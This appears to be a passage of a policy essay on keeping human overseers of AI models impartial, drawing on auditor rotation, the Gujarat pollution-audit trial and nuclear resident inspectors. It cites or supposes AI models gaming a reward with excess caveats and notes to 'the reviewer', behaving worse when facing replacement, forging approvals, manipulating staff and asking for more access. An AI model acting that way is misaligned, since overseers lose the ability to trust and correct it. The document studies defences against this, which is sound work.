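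The increase in adjustments might have other causes. Managers might submit worse drafts to see what a new partner will accept, which would explain the increase in the first year but not the last. Tianyu Zhang, who co-wrote the study, told ACCA that long relationships may encourage collusion in China because personal connections are so important there. That explanation fits the lower rate in other years better than the high rate in the last one. CUHK Business School reports that incoming and outgoing auditors in China often have close connections, which raises doubts about how well rotation works. A new partner may be reluctant to embarrass a friend by correcting the previous year's accounts.

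### American auditors over a five-year term

Gipper and colleagues obtained confidential records from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American audit firms. The records covered 3,333 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014 and included 3,852 changes of partner. The five-year limit forced 62% of these changes.

The researchers measured audit quality by whether a company later had to correct its accounts, whether inspectors found faults in the audit, and how much of the company's profit came from accounting estimates rather than cash. They also used scores that predict fraud. They then compared each company with itself to see whether these measures got worse over a partner's five years.

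Almost none did. The study was large enough to detect the accounting estimates changing by less than 0.1% of a company's assets a year, so it probably didn't miss a big effect. A straight-line trend could hide a pattern like the Chinese one, where the first and last years both look good, but Gipper and colleagues also compared individual years with the third year.

The exception was that companies announced more corrections of old accounts in the two years after a new partner arrived, as would be expected from a fresh look. With so many measures, this result could have arisen by chance, but a smaller American study had found the same thing. The faulty accounts were no more likely to date from late in a partner's term, so new partners may well find old mistakes that familiarity did not cause.

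The audit firms seem to have borne most of the cost of the knowledge lost when partners rotated. In a new partner's first year, the audit took more hours and the client paid less for it. Over the next few years, hours fell and fees rose again. Quality didn't dip in the first year, probably because of the extra work. For large and complicated clients, the incoming partner appears to have "shadowed" the outgoing one, and so done much of the learning before the handover.

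Some partners left before their five years were up without an obvious reason such as retirement or promotion. Their clients' accounts for the year before they left were more likely to need correcting later. Gipper and colleagues suggest that firms remove some partners early because their work is poor. If so, firms can notice at least some bad audits without waiting for a time limit.

### Why the two studies disagree

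The Chinese and American findings may differ partly because the studies used different measures. If an auditor makes a company slightly lower its reported profits before publication, the correction appears in the Chinese data but is not obvious in the American data. The American measures mostly capture errors that got past the auditor and that somebody found later.

American auditors also have more reasons to be careful. Investors sue them, analysts study the accounts and the PCAOB inspects their work, so a partner who likes her client still has a lot to lose by going easy on it. Gipper and colleagues think this may explain their result. They also suggest that five years is too short for much damage to build up. Because American partners must rotate off after five years, the study can't show what happens when they stay for ten, so it is weak evidence against having a limit at all.

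Shadowing may be another reason. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) notes that shadowing, gradual handovers and standard procedures within a firm could prevent a new partner from taking a fresh look. Someone who spends months learning about a client from her predecessor also learns what her predecessor thinks of it. Smith's new managers at the FBI had the same problem because they learned about Katrina Leung from him.

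Earlier research doesn't settle the disagreement. Gipper and colleagues list studies in which audit quality rose with a partner's tenure, fell with it, or rose and then fell. Many of the samples were small, and one American study had only 90 observations.

### Changing the whole audit firm

When a partner rotates, her firm usually keeps the client. The European Union also makes listed companies change audit firms, normally after ten years. The US Congress considered such a rule for Sarbanes-Oxley but asked for more study first. In a 2003 government survey, 79% of the large audit firms and big companies that replied thought changing firms made a failed audit more likely in the new firm's early years. Nearly all the large audit firms expected first-year costs to rise by more than 20%, according to TXCPA's *The Case for and Against Mandatory Rotation of Audit Firms* (2024). The audit firms had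 an interest in saying so, since they stood to lose clients.

Singer and Zhang studied how long errors stayed in the accounts of 3,465 companies. Errors lasted about 2% longer for each additional year a company had kept the same audit firm, so they lasted about 18% longer after ten years than after one, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2018). The increase stopped after ten years. The companies were not randomly assigned to keep or change auditors, so those that kept them may have differed in other ways.

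New audit firms have trouble too. The American data included 431 changes of firm. In the first year after a change, the auditor was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls, which might reflect a fresh look, but the PCAOB was also more likely to find fault with the audit. Gipper and colleagues think unfamiliarity with the client is a likely cause of both results.

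### The Gujarat trial

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial of a different system, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit cost roughly 40,000, so auditors probably skipped some measurements. For soot and other particles from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit. When independent engineers measured again, they found that 59% of the readings were over it. The auditors' invented figures tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

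The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
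- In the second year they paid by accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The auditors became far more honest. Near the end of the second year, engineers repeated readings in both groups, which gives these approximate results for all the pollutants together:

| | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to engineers |
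|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 readings in 100 to about 5. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more honestly under the new one. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the drop.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the drop depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and the estimate fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. They put the cost of the scheme at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they call these figures tentative.

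Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, but two results offer hints. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy payments began. Auditors whose work had recently been checked by engineers also became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised they could be checked there too.

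The trial can't isolate the effect of familiarity, because random assignment both broke up any close relationships between plants and auditors and stopped plants from dropping auditors who told the truth. Familiarity probably wasn't the main problem, since auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. Gujarat already had a rotation rule that, on paper, stopped an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet auditors still falsely passed 29% of readings. Rotation does little to stop auditors from lying to get hired, because the next plant will also want them to lie.

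The psychologist Max Bazerman and his co-authors argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors were able to report the truth when they had a financial incentive to. But they may never have been as involved with their clients as Bazerman had in mind.

Duflo and colleagues compare the repeat measurements with planted test cases, an idea from economic theory in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. Planted cases weren't needed in Gujarat because pollution varies by itself, so engineers could learn a lot by measuring it again.

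### Nuclear inspectors who live near the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a resident inspector programme since 1978. Each resident inspector works at one nuclear site and usually lives nearby. These inspectors resemble Nadia more than the Gujarat auditors do, because they spend years with one supervised party that doesn't choose or pay them. The NRC (2022) discourages them from going to social events with plant employees and makes them disclose any relationships with plant staff or contractors.

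The NRC also limits how long resident inspectors can stay at one site, but the limit has been hard to enforce. The agency originally planned to move inspectors at least every five years. By 1983 it hadn't forced anyone to move, because moving would have cost each inspector an average of $7,700 and many might have resigned. *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, recommended encouraging moves without requiring them.

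In 1997, the NRC limited assignments to five years but was planning to try seven (NRC, 1997). Its staff wanted to balance objectivity against experience. By 2019, its inspection manual limited every assignment to seven years (NRC, 2019). In September 2025, the commissioners raised the limit to ten years because the agency was still having difficulty filling the posts (*Staff Requirements*, 2025).

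None of these changes seems to have been based on a measurement of inspectors' objectivity. In 1997 the staff wrote that the five-year policy "appears to have contributed to maintaining objectivity", but this was a judgment, not a test result. The 2025 decision calls for a later assessment of how this and other changes affect recruitment. An undated NRC comparison with other agencies found that none of them was concerned about its employees' objectivity, and that the agency most similar to the NRC had dropped its time limits. The agencies may be unconcerned because they know from experience that long postings do no harm, or because they have never checked.

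The NRC's June 2026 inspection manual has a much less demanding safeguard. It requires resident inspectors to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site to keep them objective (NRC, 2026). An inspector who has got used to a leaking valve at her own plant may notice that another plant would have fixed it. The manual also allows about three months of overlap between an outgoing inspector and her replacement. If the two inspected the same equipment separately before comparing notes, the NRC could quite easily find out whether long service makes inspectors more lenient.

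### Capture through money and capture through familiarity

Economists say that an industry has captured its regulator when the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. Capture can be financial, because an overseer's pay or career depends on pleasing the party she supervises, or social, because she has come to like the people she oversees or to see things their way. Financial capture explains most of what went wrong in Gujarat. Social capture means being won over, and it is the main reason for limiting how long an inspector can stay at a plant.

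The safeguards differ in which of the two they address:

| Safeguard | Financial capture | Social capture |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from a central pool | Helps | No direct effect |
| Random assignment | Helps, if the supervised party can't replace the overseer | Helps at first, until they get to know each other |
| Rotation of individuals | Little effect, if the employer's interests stay the same | Helps, but loses knowledge |
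| Limits on socialising | Little effect | May help |
| Pay for accuracy | Helps | May help, by making leniency expensive |
| Independent repeat checks | Help | Help |

Repeat checks can address both because they test the decision itself, so nobody has to know why the overseer was lenient. But they depend on the checkers staying independent, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

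This distinction suggests another reading of the American audit study. A new partner has no friendship with the client, but the client still pays the same firm. If fear of losing the client causes most of the leniency, changing the partner would make little difference, even if familiarity has a strong effect in other jobs.

An AI model can't pay or promote the people who review it, but the company that makes it can. Anthropic's independence rules for outside evaluators address pressure from the company, but not the evaluators' fondness for a model. Rotating reviewers addresses fondness but can leave that pressure in place, because each new reviewer may have the same manager, who wants to release the model on time.

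A lab that found its reviewers too lenient could try to work out whether they were under commercial pressure or had been won over by a model, by looking at which models they went easy on. Commercial pressure would probably make reviewers lenient toward any model the company wants to sell. A reviewer who has been won over would probably go easy on the model she has worked with, even if the company is about to retire it.

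## Safeguards AI labs could adopt for overseers

Governments and companies that handle secrets use personnel security to manage the risk that trusted people change. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer argue in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) that personnel security should extend to AI. Martin used to run the British government's authority on protective security, and Mercer studies AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They worry mainly about the AI as an "insider", a trusted party that misuses its access. They pair each measure for staff with one for AI systems, such as vetting with pre-deployment tests and disciplinary action with decommissioning.

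Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after joining their organisation, so vetting recruits would have missed them, as it would have missed Tom, the hypothetical prison officer. Security services therefore keep checking staff after hiring them, which they call aftercare. Martin and Mercer admit that the evidence on insiders is flimsy, so personnel security offers labs ideas more than proven methods. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) proposes that a company's safety case, its structured argument that a model is safe enough to use internally, should cover the risk that the model manipulates staff.

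### Time limits and rotation

A lab could move Nadia, the hypothetical reviewer, to another model after six months. During her last two weeks, her replacement would judge the same flags separately, and they would compare answers only at the end. The lab would learn whether she had become more lenient than a newcomer, and she would know in advance that the lab was going to check her judgments.

The best support for rotating overseers comes from Chinese auditors, who seem to have become more careful just before a handover. American auditors hardly got worse over five years, so there may have been little for rotation to improve. No study shows whether a lab should limit an overseer's term to three months or three years.

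The main drawback of moving overseers to other roles is lost knowledge, and the disruption can be large. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026. The company also moved some researchers from training models to safeguards, and its product teams paused most new features. Anthropic did this to get urgent work done, not to keep anyone impartial, but it shows that a lab can move people when it thinks the reason is good enough.

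Rotation may also change little, because a reviewer who moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 may find much the same personality. A real change would mean working on another company's model, or on something that involves no model. Few labs can offer such work full-time, but they could copy the American nuclear regulator, whose resident inspectors spend a week a year at another site. A reviewer might spend that week grading logs from a competitor's model.

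### A second person

Labs could have two reviewers decide separately on the most serious flags. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though some uses are exempt. The inspector general who investigated James Smith's handling of Katrina Leung also wanted a second agent to meet each source regularly.

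A second reviewer helps more when her mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. Suppose each wrongly excuses 10% of forged approvals. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will excuse the same forgery only 1% of the time. But if both have learned to indulge the same model, they could excuse nearly all the same forgeries, and the second reviewer would catch few that the first one missed. The second reviewer should therefore normally work with a different model, and should record her decision before she sees the first reviewer's.

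Rechecking every flag would double the work of review, while rechecking a random 5% would add about 5%. A computer has to pick the sample, and staff must not be able to choose from its list the way officers at Clinton prison did.

Reviewers might welcome the chance to talk to each other. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants asked for contact with other overseers, among other things. Such conversations are probably good for morale, but they also spread opinions about the model, so they should happen after both reviewers have recorded their decisions.

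### Complete records and an outside reader

A lab can keep a complete record of the conversations between a model and its overseers, along with each decision the overseers make. Someone who never talks to the model could then read a random sample and note where she would have decided differently. She should look at what the model did before she reads its explanation. The FBI lacked such a record on Leung. Its files were scattered, and officials who knew about two serious leaks never connected them.

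Anthropic plans something similar on a larger scale. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the goal of an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company collects logs of all critical AI development and has AI search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems. The search would probably find an employee who copied a model's weights, but it would be much less likely to find one who had become slightly too forgiving, unless somebody told it what to look for.

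Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. Constantin reports that, for 11 months, the setting that turned off Anthropic's bioweapon filters for its contractors also turned off the recording of flagged messages. The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people had sent. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

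The transcripts helped Anthropic here, but the alerts were useless because they depended on the part that had failed. A lab could guard against this by sending a weekly test message that should trigger an alert and checking that it does.

The outside reader is also partly exposed to the model, because she reads what it writes, and the models in AISI's persuasion experiments used only text. A weaker model could paraphrase the logs to remove the charm, but this might also remove the exact wording of a forged quotation, which she needs to see. Overseers may also dislike having everything they type read, and some would move their frank remarks to places the lab doesn't log.

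Outside organisations could do some of this reading. METR now has staff working inside Anthropic, which also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with Hugging Face. With several evaluators, one can work closely with the models while another sees only the records.

### Regular consultation

A lab could have each overseer spend half an hour a month with someone outside their chain of command, talking about how they have come to see the model. They could discuss whether the overseer has made an exception for this model that they wouldn't make for another, whether there is a decision they would rather not write down, and how they would feel if the lab reassigned them tomorrow. Therapists have similar conversations in clinical supervision, and many think they help, although nobody seems to have shown in a trial that they prevent boundary violations.

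The meetings would take six hours per reviewer per year. A bigger problem is that people who need this kind of help tend to avoid it or leave out the important part. Making the meetings routine for everyone would deal with the avoidance. The consultant could deal with the omissions by reading some of Nadia's recent decisions first, so that she doesn't rely entirely on Nadia's account.

Confidentiality is harder to get right. If the consultant tells Nadia's manager what she hears, Nadia will learn to say nothing. But if the consultant keeps everything private, a reviewer who has plainly taken a model's side could stay in the job. As a compromise, the consultant could assign a second reviewer to Nadia's cases without giving a reason. This would work only if the lab also assigned second reviewers at random, since otherwise everyone would know what the assignment meant.

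### Forewarning

Warnings are easy to give, and in two sets of experiments they roughly halved the effect of a single persuasive conversation. A lab could tell new overseers that people often grow fond of a model without noticing, and show them real cases in which a colleague excused something she shouldn't have. It could also repeat the warning in one line on the review screen.

Training is less likely to help much after six months. Knowing the danger didn't stop Smith, and people stop reading a notice they see every day. Training would probably do more if it taught a habit, such as always opening the original message, because a reviewer can keep a habit even if she doesn't notice that her feelings have changed.

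The training should also tell overseers what to do after a lapse and promise that an early admission won't count against them. In prisons, prisoners could control an officer after a lapse because the officer feared the manager. A lab could test the warnings by showing them to a random half of its reviewers and comparing how many forged approvals each half later excuses.

### Separating contact from power

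The strictest proposal would have labs appoint "model whisperers", the only people allowed to talk to a newly trained model until the lab has checked how persuasive it is. Whisperers could not change code, permissions or anything else in the lab's systems, so a whisperer who was won over could do very little for the model. They would work in pairs with different backgrounds and take an hour's break after each hour of conversation, and the model would keep no long-term memory of them. The lab would screen them every few months and never transfer them to another job in the company.

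The FBI case supports the general idea, because for years Smith ran Leung and also approved his own messages about her. Anthropic (2026) lists non-binding plans from October 2024 that cover part of it. Under them, staff would get only temporary access to model weights, after giving a reason and getting another employee's approval. The time limit matters. Martin and Mercer note that employees tend to accumulate access because nobody cancels their old permissions. They add that an AI could ask a systems manager for more access by saying it can't do its job without it.

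The proposal was written for an AI that is better than any human at persuasion, and it assumes that a whisperer can't pass the model's influence on to anyone else. That seems doubtful, since Smith passed his view of Leung on to managers who hardly knew her. Executives would therefore need some of the raw transcripts as well as the whisperers' summary.

It might also be hard to find good people for a job with psychological screening and no prospect of promotion. And most labs would be unable to maintain the separation after the first few weeks. Constantin reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems, so many of the engineers with access to those systems presumably work with Claude all day. Separation looks realistic for a new model's first weeks and for a few major decisions, such as whether to release it, but not for everyday work.

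### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Reed, the hypothetical prisoner, could work on Tom and perhaps two or three other officers. Officers on the same wing will have had different experiences of him, and some will dislike him. A model can talk to every reviewer in the company at the same time, with the same manners and excuses, so they may all drift in the same direction at about the same speed. Comparing Nadia with her colleagues would then show nothing wrong, so the lab would have to compare her with people who work on other models, or give her cases whose answers it already knows.

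A model's memory can also outlast rotation, because many AI systems can save notes from one session to the next. If the notes record which explanations reviewers have accepted, the model can draw on them with Nadia's replacement. David Sweat stayed in his cell on nights when he didn't know the guards. Unlike the prison, a lab can read what has been remembered about its reviewers and delete it before a new one starts.

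Other differences make a lab's job easier. Martin and Mercer point out that repeated testing doesn't tire a model, and that a lab might be able to evaluate one in a day. The lab could present the same situation a thousand times, changing only the reviewer's name, to see whether the model treats some people differently. The results would be less useful if the model recognised the test, but prisons have a similar problem because prisoners behave better when they know the governor is watching.

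A lab can also return a model to an earlier point in its training and retrain it, which a prison can't do with a prisoner. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, which was still in training, had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from a point before the model had learned to do this.

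However, retraining can make an overseer's earlier checks out of date. If the lab has retrained Nadia's model since she traced those 400 genuine approvals, they are evidence only about an earlier version, and she should start checking again. She probably won't, because the model will have the same name and sound much the same.

Some of the expected differences may also not last. In March 2025, Martin and Mercer saw no obvious parallel in AI to an employee who does damage just before leaving, since current models weren't self-aware. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had behaved worse in test scenarios where it faced replacement.

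### Measuring drift with planted test cases

At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some flawed training environments, the practice tasks from which a model learns. Human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say why the reviewers dismissed them, but it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, so overwork is a more likely reason than fondness for the AI. Planted test cases would let a lab count such mistakes and get some idea of their cause.

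Suppose the lab slips 100 forged approvals into Nadia's work in her first month, and she catches 92. In her sixth month it slips in 100 new, equally difficult ones, and she catches 74.

Her performance almost certainly fell, probably by between 8 and 28 percentage points. Over the two months she caught 166 of 200 cases, or 83%. If that had been her true rate in both months, luck alone would typically have made her monthly totals differ by about five cases (the standard deviation is 5.3). The actual gap was 18, more than three times that. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 tries.

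With 20 cases a month, the same decline might appear as 18 caught and then 15, or 90% and then 75%. That looks nearly as bad as before, but a gap of three or more would happen by luck about 30% of the time, so the lab would learn very little from it. If the lab acted only on a gap of five or more, which luck would produce about 6% of the time, it would miss a real fall from 92% to 74% about two times in three.

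A lab with many reviewers needs a stricter threshold for investigating a result. If it tests 200 people every month and investigates any result that luck would produce only once in 1,000 tests, it will still investigate a blameless reviewer about every five months. It should therefore treat a bad result as a reason to look more closely, not as proof.

The fall also doesn't show that the model has won Nadia over, since she may just be tired. To find out, the lab can plant forgeries from a model she doesn't normally review. These should be the same kinds of forgery, mixed into her queue at random, with only the model's name and style changed. Here is how many she might catch out of 100:

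| Source of the forgeries | Month one | Month six, if she is tired | Month six, if she is partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her usual model | 92 | 74 | 74 |
| Another model | 91 | 75 | 90 |

Fatigue should make an overseer worse at catching forgeries from both the model she oversees and another model. If she still catches 90 from the other model but only 74 from her own, something about her own model is making the difference. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 200 tries.

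The cause could still be automation bias toward the model she knows best. The review software can help settle this by recording what she opened. If she never opened the log, she wasn't checking. If she searched for the message and cleared the flag anyway, it is much more likely that the model has won her over.

A reviewer who handles 80 flags a day gets through about 1,700 a month, so 200 planted cases would take up about 12% of a month's work. The lab could save money by running the full test only twice a year. It would also have to make sure that the planted cases look real, that reviewers don't warn each other, and that approving one has no effect on the lab's systems. Reviewers should know that planted cases exist, or they will feel tricked when they find out.

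### The case against distance

People who know a model well notice things that newcomers miss. Anthropic doesn't say who spotted the notes to an imaginary reviewer, but someone who had read thousands of the model's code comments would have been more likely to find them odd. Audit firms, similarly, seem to do worse work in their first year with a client.

The workshops run by Faas and colleagues also support this. Many participants checked the AI's grades one at a time, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as working out where the AI was strong or weak and using that to decide where to look for errors. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each, which was too little time to check every answer well. But a reviewer with a long queue of flags is in much the same position, and she can only learn a model's weak points by spending time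 with it.

Faas and colleagues also warn that oversight can become monotonous and remote from the work experts trained for. If a lab kept all its reviewers at a distance, they might get bored and miss forgeries from every model. That could easily be worse than having a few reviewers who are too fond of one model.

A lab could let a tester who knows a model well raise an alarm by herself but require a second signature when she wants to dismiss one. Her familiarity is most useful when she is looking for problems, and most dangerous when it leads her to excuse them. If she has worked with the model for two years and says something is wrong, her fondness for it probably makes her more believable. If she says a strange incident is nothing to worry about, someone less familiar with the model should look at it too.

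### Overseers who think a model deserves moral consideration

After a year with a model, an overseer might conclude that it can suffer, or that its interests matter for some other reason. She could be right, since nobody knows how to settle the question and the people who have spent the most time with a model may have seen evidence that others haven't. A lab that treats this belief as a symptom of being won over will teach its overseers to keep quiet about it, and won't find out whether it's true.

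The lab also can't simply accept the overseer's word, since a month of friendly conversation made participants in AISI's trial rate AI systems as more likely to be conscious. It should send her claim to independent reviewers who haven't worked with the model, along with full transcripts that include her own questions. The reviewers could then ask the model the opposite questions, which would have been a very useful check in Blake Lemoine's case.

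A good starting point would be Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports and its request that they publish their comments within 30 days. For claims about the model's welfare, a lab would also want a rule about reviewers' closeness to the model, and reviewers who study consciousness in animals or in patients who can't speak.

The review of concerns about a model's welfare should be separate from decisions about safety. If a model forges an approval, the overseer can report it while still arguing for the model's welfare, because the forgery matters whether or not the model can suffer. If a claim about suffering could immediately relax a restriction, a model might learn to make such claims for that reason. But the reviewers need some real influence, or the lab could use the process to ignore the concerns people raise. They could recommend changes, such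 as ending a distressing kind of test, and the lab would have to answer in writing.

Such a panel may often conclude that it doesn't know. That would still be useful, because the lab could then look for precautions that are easy to take. The panel would also let an overseer disagree with her employer openly, without having to choose between keeping quiet and leaking transcripts.

### What Anthropic and EU law require

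Several rules in Anthropic's policy would help with overseers who have been won over, although the policy has other purposes. The company promises to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, some of whom presumably know the model much less well than the people who wrote the reports. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its procedures.

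The main text of the policy has no limit on how long someone can oversee one model, no requirement to test whether reviewers have become more lenient, and no rule about closeness to a model. The reporting system is for breaches of the policy, so it doesn't obviously cover an employee who thinks that a colleague has become too lenient with a model or that a model deserves better treatment.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. It doesn't apply yet. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I. Providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to ignore or reverse a system's output and to stop the system.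 According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, a compliance summary, oversight measures must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules cover whether an overseer is able to object, but not whether she still wants to. Apart from the two-person rule for biometric matches, Article 14 contains little about independence, and it has no time limits. It also covers high-risk systems while they are in use, so it does little for staff who test a general-purpose model before release.

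Much will depend on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether the oversight works. Nadia is competent and trained and has the authority to block the model, so she would easily pass a checklist. Only a study of her decisions would show that she had stopped using that authority.

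Labs could begin such studies before any law requires them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish figures on how well they oversee the actions of AI agents. These figures could include the share of planted test cases that reviewers catch, reported separately for new reviewers and for those who have worked with the same model for a year.
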